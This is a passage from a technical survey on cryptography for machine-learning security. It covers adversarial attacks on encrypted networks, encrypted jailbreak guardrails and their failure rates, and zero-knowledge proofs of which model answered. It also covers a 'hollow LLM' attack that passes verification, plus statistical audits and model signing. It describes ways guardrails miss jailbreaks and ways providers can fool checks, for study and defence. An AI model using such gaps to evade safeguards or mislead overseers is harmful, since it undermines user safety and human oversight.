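The attack uses only the image and the decrypted scores, so it would work just as well on the same network without encryption. These results therefore don't show that encryption helped the attacker. The factor of 3 to 8 also compares one attack with another, rather than a private network with an ordinary one.

The networks are unusual, though, because their designers round the numbers inside them (to 10 bits for CIFAR-10) and replace ReLU with squaring, which is a polynomial, to suit FHE. *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, had already found that existing attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often on such networks than on ordinary ones. The paper puts the drop for SimBA-DCT's targeted attacks at about 80 per cent, but that can't describe the final success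 rates, because its table shows this attack succeeding 74 per cent of the time. The team then built a new attack suited to these networks.

The design also weakened an older defence, adding noise to the input, which had a success rate about 32 per cent lower than on an ordinary network. The team argues that squaring shrinks small noise, since 0.1² is 0.01. This explanation is less convincing than the measurement, because it holds only for values near zero. Noise of 0.1 on a value of 3 grows to 0.61, since 3.1² is 9.61 and 3² is 9.

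*RobPI* (2026) repeats the main attack and defence figures from 2022, although the earlier paper claimed only 2.5 to 3 times fewer queries. *RobPI* therefore doesn't independently confirm the audit. The networks are also weak classifiers, labelling about 75 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95 per cent for the unprotected network that AprilPyone and Kiya trained on the same images.

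Encryption prevents the server from cleaning up images or searching for long runs of near-identical queries. It also slows the attacker down, because each encrypted query took about a thousand times as long as an unencrypted one, according to the 2022 audit.

Any defence should be tested against adaptive attackers, who know how it works and adjust to it. Xue and colleagues tried one kind, a client that averages repeated answers to reduce the noise, within the same total number of queries. In the worst case, the share of targeted attacks that failed fell from 91.9 to 83.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 88.7 to 71.9 per cent on the retina photographs. Giving the noise an average of 3 instead of 0 recovered most of the loss. It isn't clear why, since a constant added to every answer cancels when the client compares two answers. Many published defences against adversarial images have later failed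 against adaptive attacks, so a test by the defence's own designers against one type of adaptive attacker is weak evidence that the defence works.

### Checking a prompt that the provider cannot read

With a language model, the hidden input is a prompt. Providers usually have rules about which prompts the model may answer, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model break them. Developers train models to refuse forbidden requests, and that training still works under encryption because its effects are in the weights. Many providers also run a guardrail, a separate check that blocks suspicious prompts or answers. An ordinary guardrail needs plaintext, so it doesn't work on ciphertexts.

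In September 2026, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, proposed running the guardrail under encryption as well. The server computes a verdict that it can't read and uses it to choose between the model's answer and a refusal:

Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise

- Y is the model's next token. The system writes it as a list with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else.
- R is the matching token of a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request."
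- g is the encrypted verdict, close to 1 if the guardrail accepts the prompt and close to 0 if it doesn't.
- The noise is (1 − g) times a list of small random numbers that the server draws afresh for each token and doesn't show the client.
- Z is what the client decrypts. The position of its largest entry gives the token to display.

The server calculates a safety score p and then computes g = (1 + sgn(p − δ))/2, where δ is a threshold and sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The server approximates sgn with a polynomial, so g may come out as 0.02 instead of 0.

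The noise deals with this error. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model chose the first, and the refusal uses the fourth. With g = 0.02 and no noise, the client would decrypt (0.02, 0, 0, 0.98). The fourth value is the largest, so the client gets the refusal, but the 0.02 shows which token the model chose. If the server's random numbers are (−0.10, 0.14, 0.05, 0.03), the client gets about (−0.08, 0.14, 0.05, 1.01) instead. The fourth value is still the largest, and the first no longer stands out. If the guardrail accepts the prompt, 1 − g is close to 0 and the noise almost disappears. How well the noise hides a blocked answer depends on how small g is compared with it.

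The design assumes a semi-honest server and a client that follows the protocol but may encrypt any prompt. This is a realistic model of a chatbot user with bad intentions, and few earlier papers on encrypted inference considered such a user.

### How well the encrypted guardrails worked

Min and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three existing guardrails. Llama Guard is a second language model that scores the prompt as safe or unsafe. JBShield compares the main model's activations on the prompt with patterns typical of harmful prompts and jailbreaks. GradSafe identifies unsafe prompts by how the weights would have to change to make the model comply, because these changes tend to be similar for all such prompts.

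The test set contained 2,215 jailbreak attempts of six types and 1,805 harmless prompts. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The figures for attacks are averages over the six types.

| Guardrail | Attacks that got a harmful answer | Attack prompts the guardrail accepted | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | All | None | None |
| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 38.7% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB |
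| JBShield | 11.0% | 77.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 10.8% | 62.3% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |

The detailed results imply that 297 attempts succeeded with no guardrail. Llama Guard stopped 70 of these, GradSafe three and JBShield none. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attack prompts on average, but the model gave no harmful answer to those prompts even without a guardrail. For one of the six attack types, all three guardrails let through at least 98.5 per cent of attempts.

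The encrypted guardrails reached the same verdict as their ordinary versions in 99.7 per cent of cases, so they had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, and encryption was hardly to blame for their errors. A better guardrail should work equally well under encryption, provided that its calculations suit FHE. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some specially constructed language models, no efficient filter outside the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

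None of the guardrails delayed the response, because generating 200 tokens under encryption takes so long that each check finished first. This required running the checks on a second GPU. Llama Guard can also share the main model's ciphertexts, which avoids the 140 GiB but cuts the batch size from sixteen requests to eight.

### Who learns the verdict

The verdict g stays encrypted, so the provider never learns that anyone attempted a jailbreak. It can't suspend the account, warn other companies or use real attempts to improve the guardrail. Min and colleagues point out that an ordinary service can fall back on human moderators when automatic checks fail, but moderators can't read what passes through an encrypted service. Providers face the same difficulty with clients who copy a model by querying it, but one successful jailbreak prompt may be enough to do harm.

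A system could in principle reveal only g, which would give the provider a sign of abuse but reduce the privacy of honest users. At Llama Guard's error rate in these tests, about 18 of every 1,000 harmless prompts would cast suspicion on the users who sent them, and the provider could not read the prompts to clear them.

In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the verdict to the user instead. Their system, SealCall, checks what an AI agent is about to do, such as sending a price quotation to a customer. A controller that the user trusts turns the user's instructions, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. An outside auditor computes how similar this list is to encrypted examples of unsafe actions. The controller decrypts the similarities and blocks the action if the highest one is over a threshold.

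Each encrypted check took only 0.176 seconds in a typical configuration, because comparing lists takes far less computation than running a language model. On 1,252 proposed actions, SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). Encryption changed none of the 760 decisions that the team compared. SealCall suits users who want protection from their own agent's mistakes, but not a provider that needs protection from its users, because the user's side makes the final decision.

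### Adversarial inputs that are too hard to find

Cryptography has so far left a model's weaknesses unchanged, but some researchers have asked whether it could remove them. Most provable defences try to guarantee that no adversarial input exists near an ordinary one. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) seek a weaker guarantee, similar to the one most encryption relies on, that adversarial inputs may exist but nobody can find them with feasible computing power.

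Garg and colleagues' main construction uses digital signatures. Suppose a credit bureau signs the figures (3, 1), and the lender's program rejects any application whose signature doesn't match. The formula would still give (3.4, 0.6) a score of 10, but the applicant has no valid signature for those figures and can't feasibly forge one. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one matched. Garg and colleagues prove that a vulnerable classifier can be the basis for a related task in which attackers with realistic computing power gain almost nothing by changing inputs, while those with unlimited power do about as well as before.

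In this construction the program may refuse to answer, which a car approaching a road sign cannot always do. They prove a similar result without refusals for a second, specially built task, where the classifier is almost never wrong against attackers with limited computing power but is wrong about half the time against attackers with unlimited computing power. They also prove a converse, that any real gap between the classifier's robustness to the two kinds of attacker implies that some problems are hard to solve in typical cases. Robustness that depends on the attacker's limited computing power therefore always needs a hardness assumption.

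These proofs show that suitable tasks exist, but the tasks are artificial. Ordinary photographs don't come with signatures, and a camera's signature wouldn't reveal a sticker on a road sign. Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classification can benefit from computational hardness.

### Secret keys for image classifiers

Another approach gives the classifier a secret key. AprilPyone and Kiya divide each image into small blocks, such as 4 by 4 pixels, and transform each block using the key. One version shuffles the pixel values in a block, another inverts half of them, and a third replaces half of them using a cipher. The provider trains the network on transformed images and applies the same transformation to each new one. An attacker without the key can't calculate exactly how a change to the original image will affect the network.

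In the published results, the cipher version with 4-by-4 blocks classified 92.3 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 91.5 per cent when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 3 per cent of its range. A network trained on adversarial images classified 83.8 per cent correctly without an attack and 46.4 per cent with one. AprilPyone and Kiya also tested the defence against adaptive attackers, who guessed the key, combined 30 different keys or trained a substitute network, and report that it remained effective.

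Other versions did much worse. An earlier method that shuffled the whole image reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 65 per cent, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection, to 10 per cent. Inverting half the numbers worked well in blocks of 4 by 4, but in blocks of 16 by 16 one standard attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Larger blocks allow far more possible keys, which in cryptography normally makes an attack harder, so the protection here can't come simply from the difficulty of guessing the key.

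The transformation is deterministic, so it would fail the secrecy game, although researchers in this field call the transformed images "encrypted". No theorem connects the defence to a hard problem. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the network's output for images transformed with the correct key. If a public service applied the key itself, any customer would see this output. Their results are therefore hard to compare with those for RobPI, where the attacker is such a customer.

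The 2022 survey *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* covers the same three versions among other uses of such keys. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposes using several networks with different keys. It builds on an earlier finding that, with some of these transformations, an adversarial image made for one network is less likely to fool one with a different key.

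### Refusing an input or answering it correctly

A defender can respond to an adversarial input by detecting and refusing it, as guardrails and signature checks do, or by answering correctly anyway, which researchers call mitigation. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) defines both as a game between a defender who trains a model and an attacker who then submits inputs. Both players have limited computing power, and the defence must not substantially reduce the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

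They prove that any classification task that allows mitigation also allows detection, and vice versa. Mitigation makes detection possible because a defender who can find the correct label for any input can compare it with the model's label and refuse the input if they differ. This reasoning relies on there being only one correct label, so it fails for tasks such as writing, where two different answers may both be good. For one such generative task, they prove that mitigation is possible and detection is not, assuming that a form of FHE, short zero-knowledge proofs and unforgeable signatures exist. The result shows that giving a better answer can provide protection that refusing inputs can't. The task is artificial, though, so the result doesn't show that chatbots would be better off without guardrails.

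The October 2026 version of the paper, which has a new title and a third author, is *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025). It proves that a defence which does extra computation after seeing the input can be stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model. In its example, each question is a point in a long calculation whose steps must run one after another, and a correct answer is a point sufficiently far ahead. Encryption can hide how far along the question is. A fixed model can't supply points beyond those its training had time to reach, but a defender who computes on demand can continue from wherever the question starts, using FHE to avoid decrypting it. If training took a million steps, about a thousand extra steps per question are enough.

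Experiments on real models are less clear. Gluch and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and others in which reasoning models resisted many kinds of attack better when they reasoned for longer. They also cite a 2022 study of defences that do extra computation on each input, which found that none improved on fixed defences and all made inference slower. The defence in Gluch and colleagues' proof doesn't use the trained model when it answers, so it doesn't closely resemble a chatbot that reasons for longer. Encrypted inference is also already slow, so adding computation would be hard.

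## Zero-knowledge proofs that a provider ran the promised model

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell from the reply which model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of the risks: a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the tokens on their way back. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) adds that the provider might store the weights at lower precision than advertised or cut the answer short.

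These are all failures of correct computation. Attestation helps customers who trust the chip maker, while Bel-0 offers no evidence of correctness. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could convince customers without special hardware or access to the weights.

### Commit, answer, prove

Suppose the lender buys its scores from a scoring company that keeps the weights 3, −2 and 1 secret.

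1. The company publishes the form of its model, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3, and a commitment to the weights. The commitment is a hash of the three weights together with a long random number.
2. The lender sends x = (4, 2).
3. The company returns the score, 9.
4. The company also returns a proof that it knows three weights and a random number that match the published hash, and that these weights give 9 on (4, 2).
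5. The lender's software checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

The company can't change its weights later, because nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash. The random number keeps the weights secret. Without it, anyone who suspected that the weights were whole numbers between −10 and 10 could hash all 9,261 combinations and find the right one.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the same sequence for language models. The customer knows the architecture A, the prompt x, the answer y and the commitment. The check succeeds if some weights W match the commitment and make A produce y from x.

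The commitment ties every answer to the same weights, but it doesn't show that these are the weights the company advertised. With an open model, customers can check this themselves. Solberg's system, Sable, leaves out the random number so that anyone can recompute the commitment from the public weights. If the model is secret, customers have to trust the company about which weights it committed to. Customers also get no confidentiality, since the company needs to read x to compute y.

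### Freivalds' test

A proof is of little use if checking it takes as much work as running the model. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s checks a product much faster than any known method can compute it.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], written row by row. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the provider returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]] instead. The customer picks a list r, say (1, 1), and computes two things:

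- C·r = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)
- A·(B·r) = A·(11, 15) = (41, 93)

The results differ, so C is wrong. If the customer had picked r = (1, 0), both calculations would have given (19, 43), and the customer would have missed the error because the 0 cancels the column containing it.

Drawing the entries of r from a large range fixes this. The error in C is 1 in the bottom right corner, so the two results differ by r2 and match only if r2 = 0. If r2 is drawn at random from the numbers modulo a prime p, the chance of that is 1 in p. More errors don't improve the provider's odds, because whatever the other entries of r are, only one value of the entry that multiplies a given error can make the total difference in that row zero. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and Sable draws its random challenges from an even larger set with about 2^124 elements.

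For n-by-n matrices, the test takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes n³. The test takes more when n = 2 (12 compared with eight) but far fewer when n = 4,096 (about 50 million compared with 69 billion).

The provider must fix C before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any values in the second column of C. To avoid a back-and-forth exchange for every proof, designers usually compute r by hashing everything the provider has claimed so far, so changing a claim also changes r. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir transform.

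### Sum-check

Freivalds' test requires the customer to have both matrices, but one holds the secret weights and the other holds the model's intermediate values. The sum-check protocol requires the customer to have much less, because it reduces a claim about a long sum of a polynomial's values to a claim about the polynomial's value at a single random point.

The 50 in the example is 3·6 + 4·8, the dot product of the row (3, 4) and the column (6, 8). The provider treats the row as the line a(t) = 3 + t, which gives 3 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1, and likewise treats the column as b(t) = 6 + 2t.

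1. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends g(t) = 18 + 12t + 2t².
2. The customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The customer picks a random t, say 5, and finds g(5) = 128.
4. The customer checks that a(5)·b(5) = 8·16 = 128.

To claim 51, the provider must send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13t + 2t², which passes step 2. At t = 5 this polynomial gives 133, so step 4 fails. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the false claim passes with probability at most 2/p. Longer lists need one round for each doubling in length, so 4,096 entries need 12 rounds.

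In step 4 the customer must get a(5) and b(5) without seeing the row or the column. If the row holds weights, the provider supplies a(5) = 8 with evidence that it matches the commitment. If the column is the output of an earlier layer, b(5) = 16 becomes a new claim about that layer, and the two sides repeat the procedure there. They work backwards from the answer until they reach the prompt, which the customer knows.

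The value a(5) = 8 gives the customer one equation about the secret row. A zero-knowledge version hides such values with random masks. Sable has no masks, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights of a closed model. He therefore recommends Sable for open models, and for auditors rather than ordinary customers.

### Lookup arguments

Sum-check suits sums and products, but not steps such as ReLU or softmax. For such steps, the provider and customer agree on a table of all permitted input-output pairs. A small table for ReLU would contain (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The provider must then prove that every pair it used is in the table.

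Suppose it used (−1, 0) twice and (2, 2) once. A random multiplier, say 10, turns each pair into one number, the input plus ten times the output. That gives −1, 22 and −1. The provider also states how often it used each row, and the customer's software checks at a random z that

1/(z + 1) + 1/(z − 22) + 1/(z + 1) = 2/(z + 1) + 1/(z − 22)

The left side has a term for each use, and the right side has one for each row. A false pair such as (−1, 1) becomes 9 and adds 1/(z − 9) to the left side. No choice of counts for the real rows can then make the two sides equal, except at a few values of z.

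A provider could defeat this argument by using the same false pair exactly p times, because adding the same fraction p times gives zero modulo p. Sable needs 720 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, far more than its p of 2.1 billion, so Solberg splits them into 726 groups, each with fewer than p lookups. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) describes another system built around lookups, which it applies directly to the operations in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models.

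### The integer version of a model

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while language models normally calculate with rounded decimals. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many requests the GPU is handling at once. If the difference in rounding changes one token, all the tokens after it can change too.

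Solberg solves this by defining an integer version of the model in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. The provider must serve that version because the proof covers it, not the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, he compared the integer version with the original and two common compressed versions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Same next token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
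|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| INT8 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The loss on the two tests is small, but the integer version differs from the original more often than either compressed version does. A customer worried that the provider has secretly compressed the model would therefore be accepting a larger change than the one they want to rule out. Solberg traces about a third of the loss to the 8-bit numbers used in attention. Using more precise numbers there would increase proving time by an estimated 30 to 68 per cent.

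### Proving times

In 2024 zkLLM proved inference for Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, on a text of 2,048 tokens. This took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU, and the proofs were only about 200 KB. In 2025 zkGPT proved inference for GPT-2, a model roughly a hundred times smaller, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

By late 2026, several teams could prove inference for larger models. Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve in November, and Sable and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) appeared the same month. *FlashProve-Next* covers a whole reply with an 8 MiB zero-knowledge proof.

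| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights) | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per text | Yes |

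Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on the dense Qwen2.5 model, partly because of a newer GPU. FlashProve is about as fast per weight used. (Maverick uses only 16 billion of its weights for any one token.)

The systems prove different things, though. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof normally checks one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. The 223 seconds therefore cover 24 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a complete one. Sable checks every generated token, where the reply stops, and sampling from an agreed random seed. FlashProve's advantages are that it hides the weights and that its designers have proved the protocol secure in the proof checker Lean,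 although they have tested the program that implements it rather than proved it correct.

Proving still takes far more computation than answering. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own server software, and about 90 times as long as a well-tuned server running the FP8 version. Solberg calculates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports FlashProve's release as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

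On 11 August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had made such proofs practical. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls its benchmarks, run on a single H100 GPU, alpha results. It also describes its 16K-token window and its use of whole numbers in matrix multiplication as temporary limits. Sable has much the same limits.

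For customers, the size of a proof can matter more than speed. Few people would download a 134.8 MiB proof to check a page of text, and checking it takes about 19 seconds on one processor core. One solution is recursion, in which the provider proves that it has checked the long proof and sends only this second, shorter proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) builds a system this way. Solberg has so far built only the part of the recursive step that handles hashing. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer so that many machines can work in parallel. A customer can check a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds.

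Providers can also save money by proving only some answers. If a proof adds 50 times the cost of ordinary service, and customers choose one answer in 100 to be proved after receiving it, the average added cost falls to half that of ordinary service. As with spot checks on Bel-0, a provider that cheats regularly would soon be caught. The provider must record enough about each answer to reproduce it exactly.

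### Valid proofs for an inflated model

Suppose the scoring company advertises a more sophisticated model with a second layer, which takes the score s and computes w4·s + w5. The company commits to w4 = 1 and w5 = 0. The second layer then outputs s unchanged, so the company can skip it when serving customers. Every proof is still valid, because the five committed weights do give the answer the company returned.

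In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed that a provider can declare a large language model architecture, choose weights that make it behave exactly like a small model, and run only the small one. They call the result a hollow LLM. The cryptography still works as intended, because the proof is meant to show that suitable weights exist, not to measure how much work the provider did. But some people expect it to measure that too. Gong and colleagues quote glossaries from two cryptocurrency companies, Ledger and CoinGecko, which say that these certificates include the model's size.

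In one experiment, a provider declared a model with 12 layers of width 1,024 but served one with 6 layers of width 512. For comparison, an honest provider ran a model of the declared size.

| | Time to process the prompt | Time to generate tokens | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, honestly declared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45.6 KB |
| Small model declared as large | 1 | 1 | 4.81 | 88.3 KB |
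| Large model, honestly declared | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.74 | 88.3 KB |

The times are multiples of those in the first row. The cheating provider uses only as much compute to answer as the small model needs, but its proofs look just like those for the large model.

The provider still has to generate those proofs, which limits what it can save. If proving takes 50 times as long as running the declared model, and the provider proves every answer, cutting token generation to a third saves little more than 1 per cent of the total. If it proves only one answer in 100, it saves about 45 per cent. The attack is therefore profitable mainly when the provider proves only a sample of its answers, which is also what would make proofs affordable.

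The reviewers who accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy doubted that providers have a motive to exaggerate model size, because users tend to judge a model by its answers rather than its number of weights. A provider will gain little from a slight exaggeration and will disappoint its customers with a large one. This objection is partly persuasive in a competitive market, but less so where a contract or regulation refers to model size, because a provider can then benefit from exaggerating without having to impress anyone with the answers.

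The attack doesn't work on open models whose weights customers can inspect. For secret models, the provider could prove that certain weights aren't zero, but Gong and colleagues point out that this adds overhead and that an attacker may find other weights that pass the check. They also suggest surprise tests with difficult prompts, or running the model in a trusted execution environment.

### Claims about accuracy, fairness and training

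A proof of inference also doesn't establish that the model is good. If the scoring company commits to +2 where the formula should have −2, it can prove the resulting score of 17 as easily as the correct score of 9. It can also prove the outputs of a model that treats some applicants unfairly, was trained on stolen records or is vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

A provider can prove some statements about qualities such as accuracy and fairness, but someone must first define those statements as calculations. For accuracy, the provider can run the committed weights on a public test set and prove the score. Customers then know that the model they are using earned that score, which they can't learn from an ordinary published benchmark. They still don't know whether the model saw the test questions in training. For fairness, a lender could prove its approval rates for two groups in an agreed set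 of applications, but the proof wouldn't cover a third group.

Proving robustness also requires a mathematical bound on how much the score can change. As in the previous section, changing each input of the lending formula by at most t moves the score by at most 5t, so an applicant with a score of 8 can't reach 10 unless t is at least 0.4. The scoring company can prove in zero knowledge that the sizes of its two secret input weights add up to 5, and a regulator can calculate these limits from that sum. The robustness comes from the small weights. If the weights were 30 and −20, the company could also prove that their sizes add up to 50, but the same applicant could reach 10 by changing each input by only 0.04.

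Proofs of training cover an earlier stage, in which the developer commits to its data and proves that running the agreed training program on that data produced the committed weights. This takes much more computation than proving one answer, because training repeats its calculations many times. Two earlier systems, Kaizen and ZKAudit, require separate proving work for each training step. DPproof, which certifies differentially private training, requires the auditor to stay online throughout.

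*zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training instead, and reports that this takes less time for a large language model than earlier systems needed for one training step of a much smaller model. Its benchmarks used the published dimensions of real models but synthetic numbers, so they measure the resources a certificate requires but don't show that anyone has certified a real model. Whatever the method, a commitment to the data can't show that the records are true or that the developer had permission to use them.

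### Statistical checks

Customers who can accept some uncertainty can use checks that require much less computation. The simplest, described earlier for Bel-0, is to compare the provider's answers with those of a copy of the promised model. If the provider always returns the most likely token, an auditor can check a reply position by position. In Solberg's measurements, the FP8 version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the original at 4.5 per cent of positions. If disagreements were independent, the FP8 version would match the original on 100 positions in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. The auditor has to allow for a few mismatches even from an honest provider because of the rounding differences described above.

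Gong and colleagues list more elaborate audits for model substitution, which compare distributions of answers or use signals such as timing and traffic patterns. These audits work best when the auditor has the model's weights or an official version of the service for comparison. If only one company offers the model and keeps its weights secret, the auditor may have nothing to compare it with.

Other methods ask the provider for information from inside the model, which reveals far more than a single token does. Solberg describes TOPLOC (2025), in which the provider sends hashes of features of the model's internal values, and a checker who has the model tests whether they are approximately right. MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme, lists a method called Activation-DiFR, which compresses internal values into short fingerprints. Given an honest model and one whose weights had been cut to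 4 bits, it would tell them apart more than 99.9 per cent of the time from two output tokens. The provider also sends 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods require.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a copy of the model. The provider commits to the weights and to all the internal values it computed for an answer. The customer then picks random paths through the network, from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals only the values and weights along them. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and a proof was about 3.4 MB. In the team's measurements, a zkLLM proof of the same model took 388 seconds but was only 183 kB and hid the weights completely.

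The faster method assumes that models which behave differently also have noticeably different internal values. This is probably true of an existing cheap model, but less certain for one that an attacker has built to pass the check.

| Check | What the checker needs | Extra work for the provider | What might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment | Tens of times the inference | A small model declared as a large one |
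| Random paths | The commitment | Milliseconds | Changes that the sampled paths miss |
| Fingerprints of internal values | A copy of the model | Small | A substitute with similar internal values |
| Comparing answers | A copy or an official service | None | A substitute with similar answers |

For an open model, fingerprints seem the most practical choice at present, since they detect the most likely kind of cheating with almost no overhead. Proofs are more useful where the weights are secret or where the provider has a strong reason to design a substitute model that passes statistical tests.

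### Correct answers to hidden questions

None of these checks hides the prompt from the provider. In verifiable FHE, the server computes on ciphertexts and proves that it did so correctly. It doesn't need a secret key to produce the proof, because the proof is about ciphertexts.

In the Bel-0 example, the applicant sent (123, 942) and (45, 334), and the honest server returned (279, 178). It would now also prove that its committed weights turn the two pairs it received into the pair it returned:

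- 3·123 − 2·45 = 279
- 3·942 − 2·334 + 20 = 2178, which is 178 modulo 1000

The server that used a weight of 2 for income could not prove these two equations for its reply, (156, 236). The proof also stops the malicious server from learning the secret key by sending (20, 0) and (1, 0), provided the applicant's device checks the proof before it decrypts anything.

The difficulty is how long proving takes. If it took 50 times as long as computing, as it does for Sable, the proof for one of Bel-0's one-minute answers would take 50 minutes on the same machines. It would probably take even longer, since arithmetic on ciphertexts uses much larger numbers than Sable does.

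MPC can also provide both secrecy and correctness if the protocol is secure against a malicious server. The tags that stop a client from changing its shares in Muse can also stop the server from changing its shares if the client holds the secret numbers α and β. But a malicious party may choose any input, and in private inference the server's input is the model, so the server can use a worthless model and still follow the protocol perfectly. To prevent this, the protocol can first check the weights against a published commitment, which requires extra computation.

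*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) avoids the computationally heavy cryptography and also tests the model's quality. The client mixes several copies of each real query with public examples whose answers it knows, shuffles them and submits them through a private inference protocol. It accepts the results only if all copies of a query get the same answer and the model is accurate enough on the public examples.

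Suppose an applicant submits three copies of one application and five public past cases. To change the applicant's result unnoticed, the server has to alter all three copies and none of the past cases. It can't read any of the eight inputs, and there are 56 ways to choose three of them, so its chance of picking the right three is 1 in 56. Adding more copies and past cases reduces that chance. A server that uses a bad model for everything gives consistent answers to the copies but fails on the past cases.

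Fusion ran 48 times faster than LevioSA, an earlier protocol secure against malicious servers, and used about 1/31 as much communication. Running ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, over a long-distance connection took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of communication. That was 1.18 times faster than a semi-honest protocol, with less than half the communication. Fusion can achieve this because it can be built on whichever semi-honest protocol is fastest. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to language models and argues that any method of private inference can also provide some verification with little overhead.

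Fusion works well for a clinic that classifies scans in batches and can find public scans with known diagnoses. It works less well for a chatbot, because few prompts have a single right answer. Its accuracy test also covers only inputs that resemble the public examples, so a model that does well on those could still misclassify an unusual patient's scan.

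## Signed model files that contain a backdoor

Many organisations download a model and run it on their own machines, so they need to know what they have downloaded rather than which model a provider ran. The file may have passed through several websites, and an altered weight looks like any other number.

A digital signature shows who approved the model file and whether it has changed since then. The signature is still valid if the publisher, or a contractor who trained the model, put a backdoor in the file before it was signed.

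### Signing with small numbers

A signature scheme uses a private key to sign files and a matching public key to check the signatures. RSA is one of the oldest schemes. In an example with unrealistically small numbers, the lender's public key is the pair 55 and 3, and its private key is 27. Anyone who knows the factors of 55 can easily calculate the private key.

Suppose the hash of the lender's model file is 7. The lender computes 7^27 modulo 55 and publishes the result, 28, as the signature. To check it, a user computes 28^3 modulo 55, gets 7, and compares this with the hash of the downloaded file.

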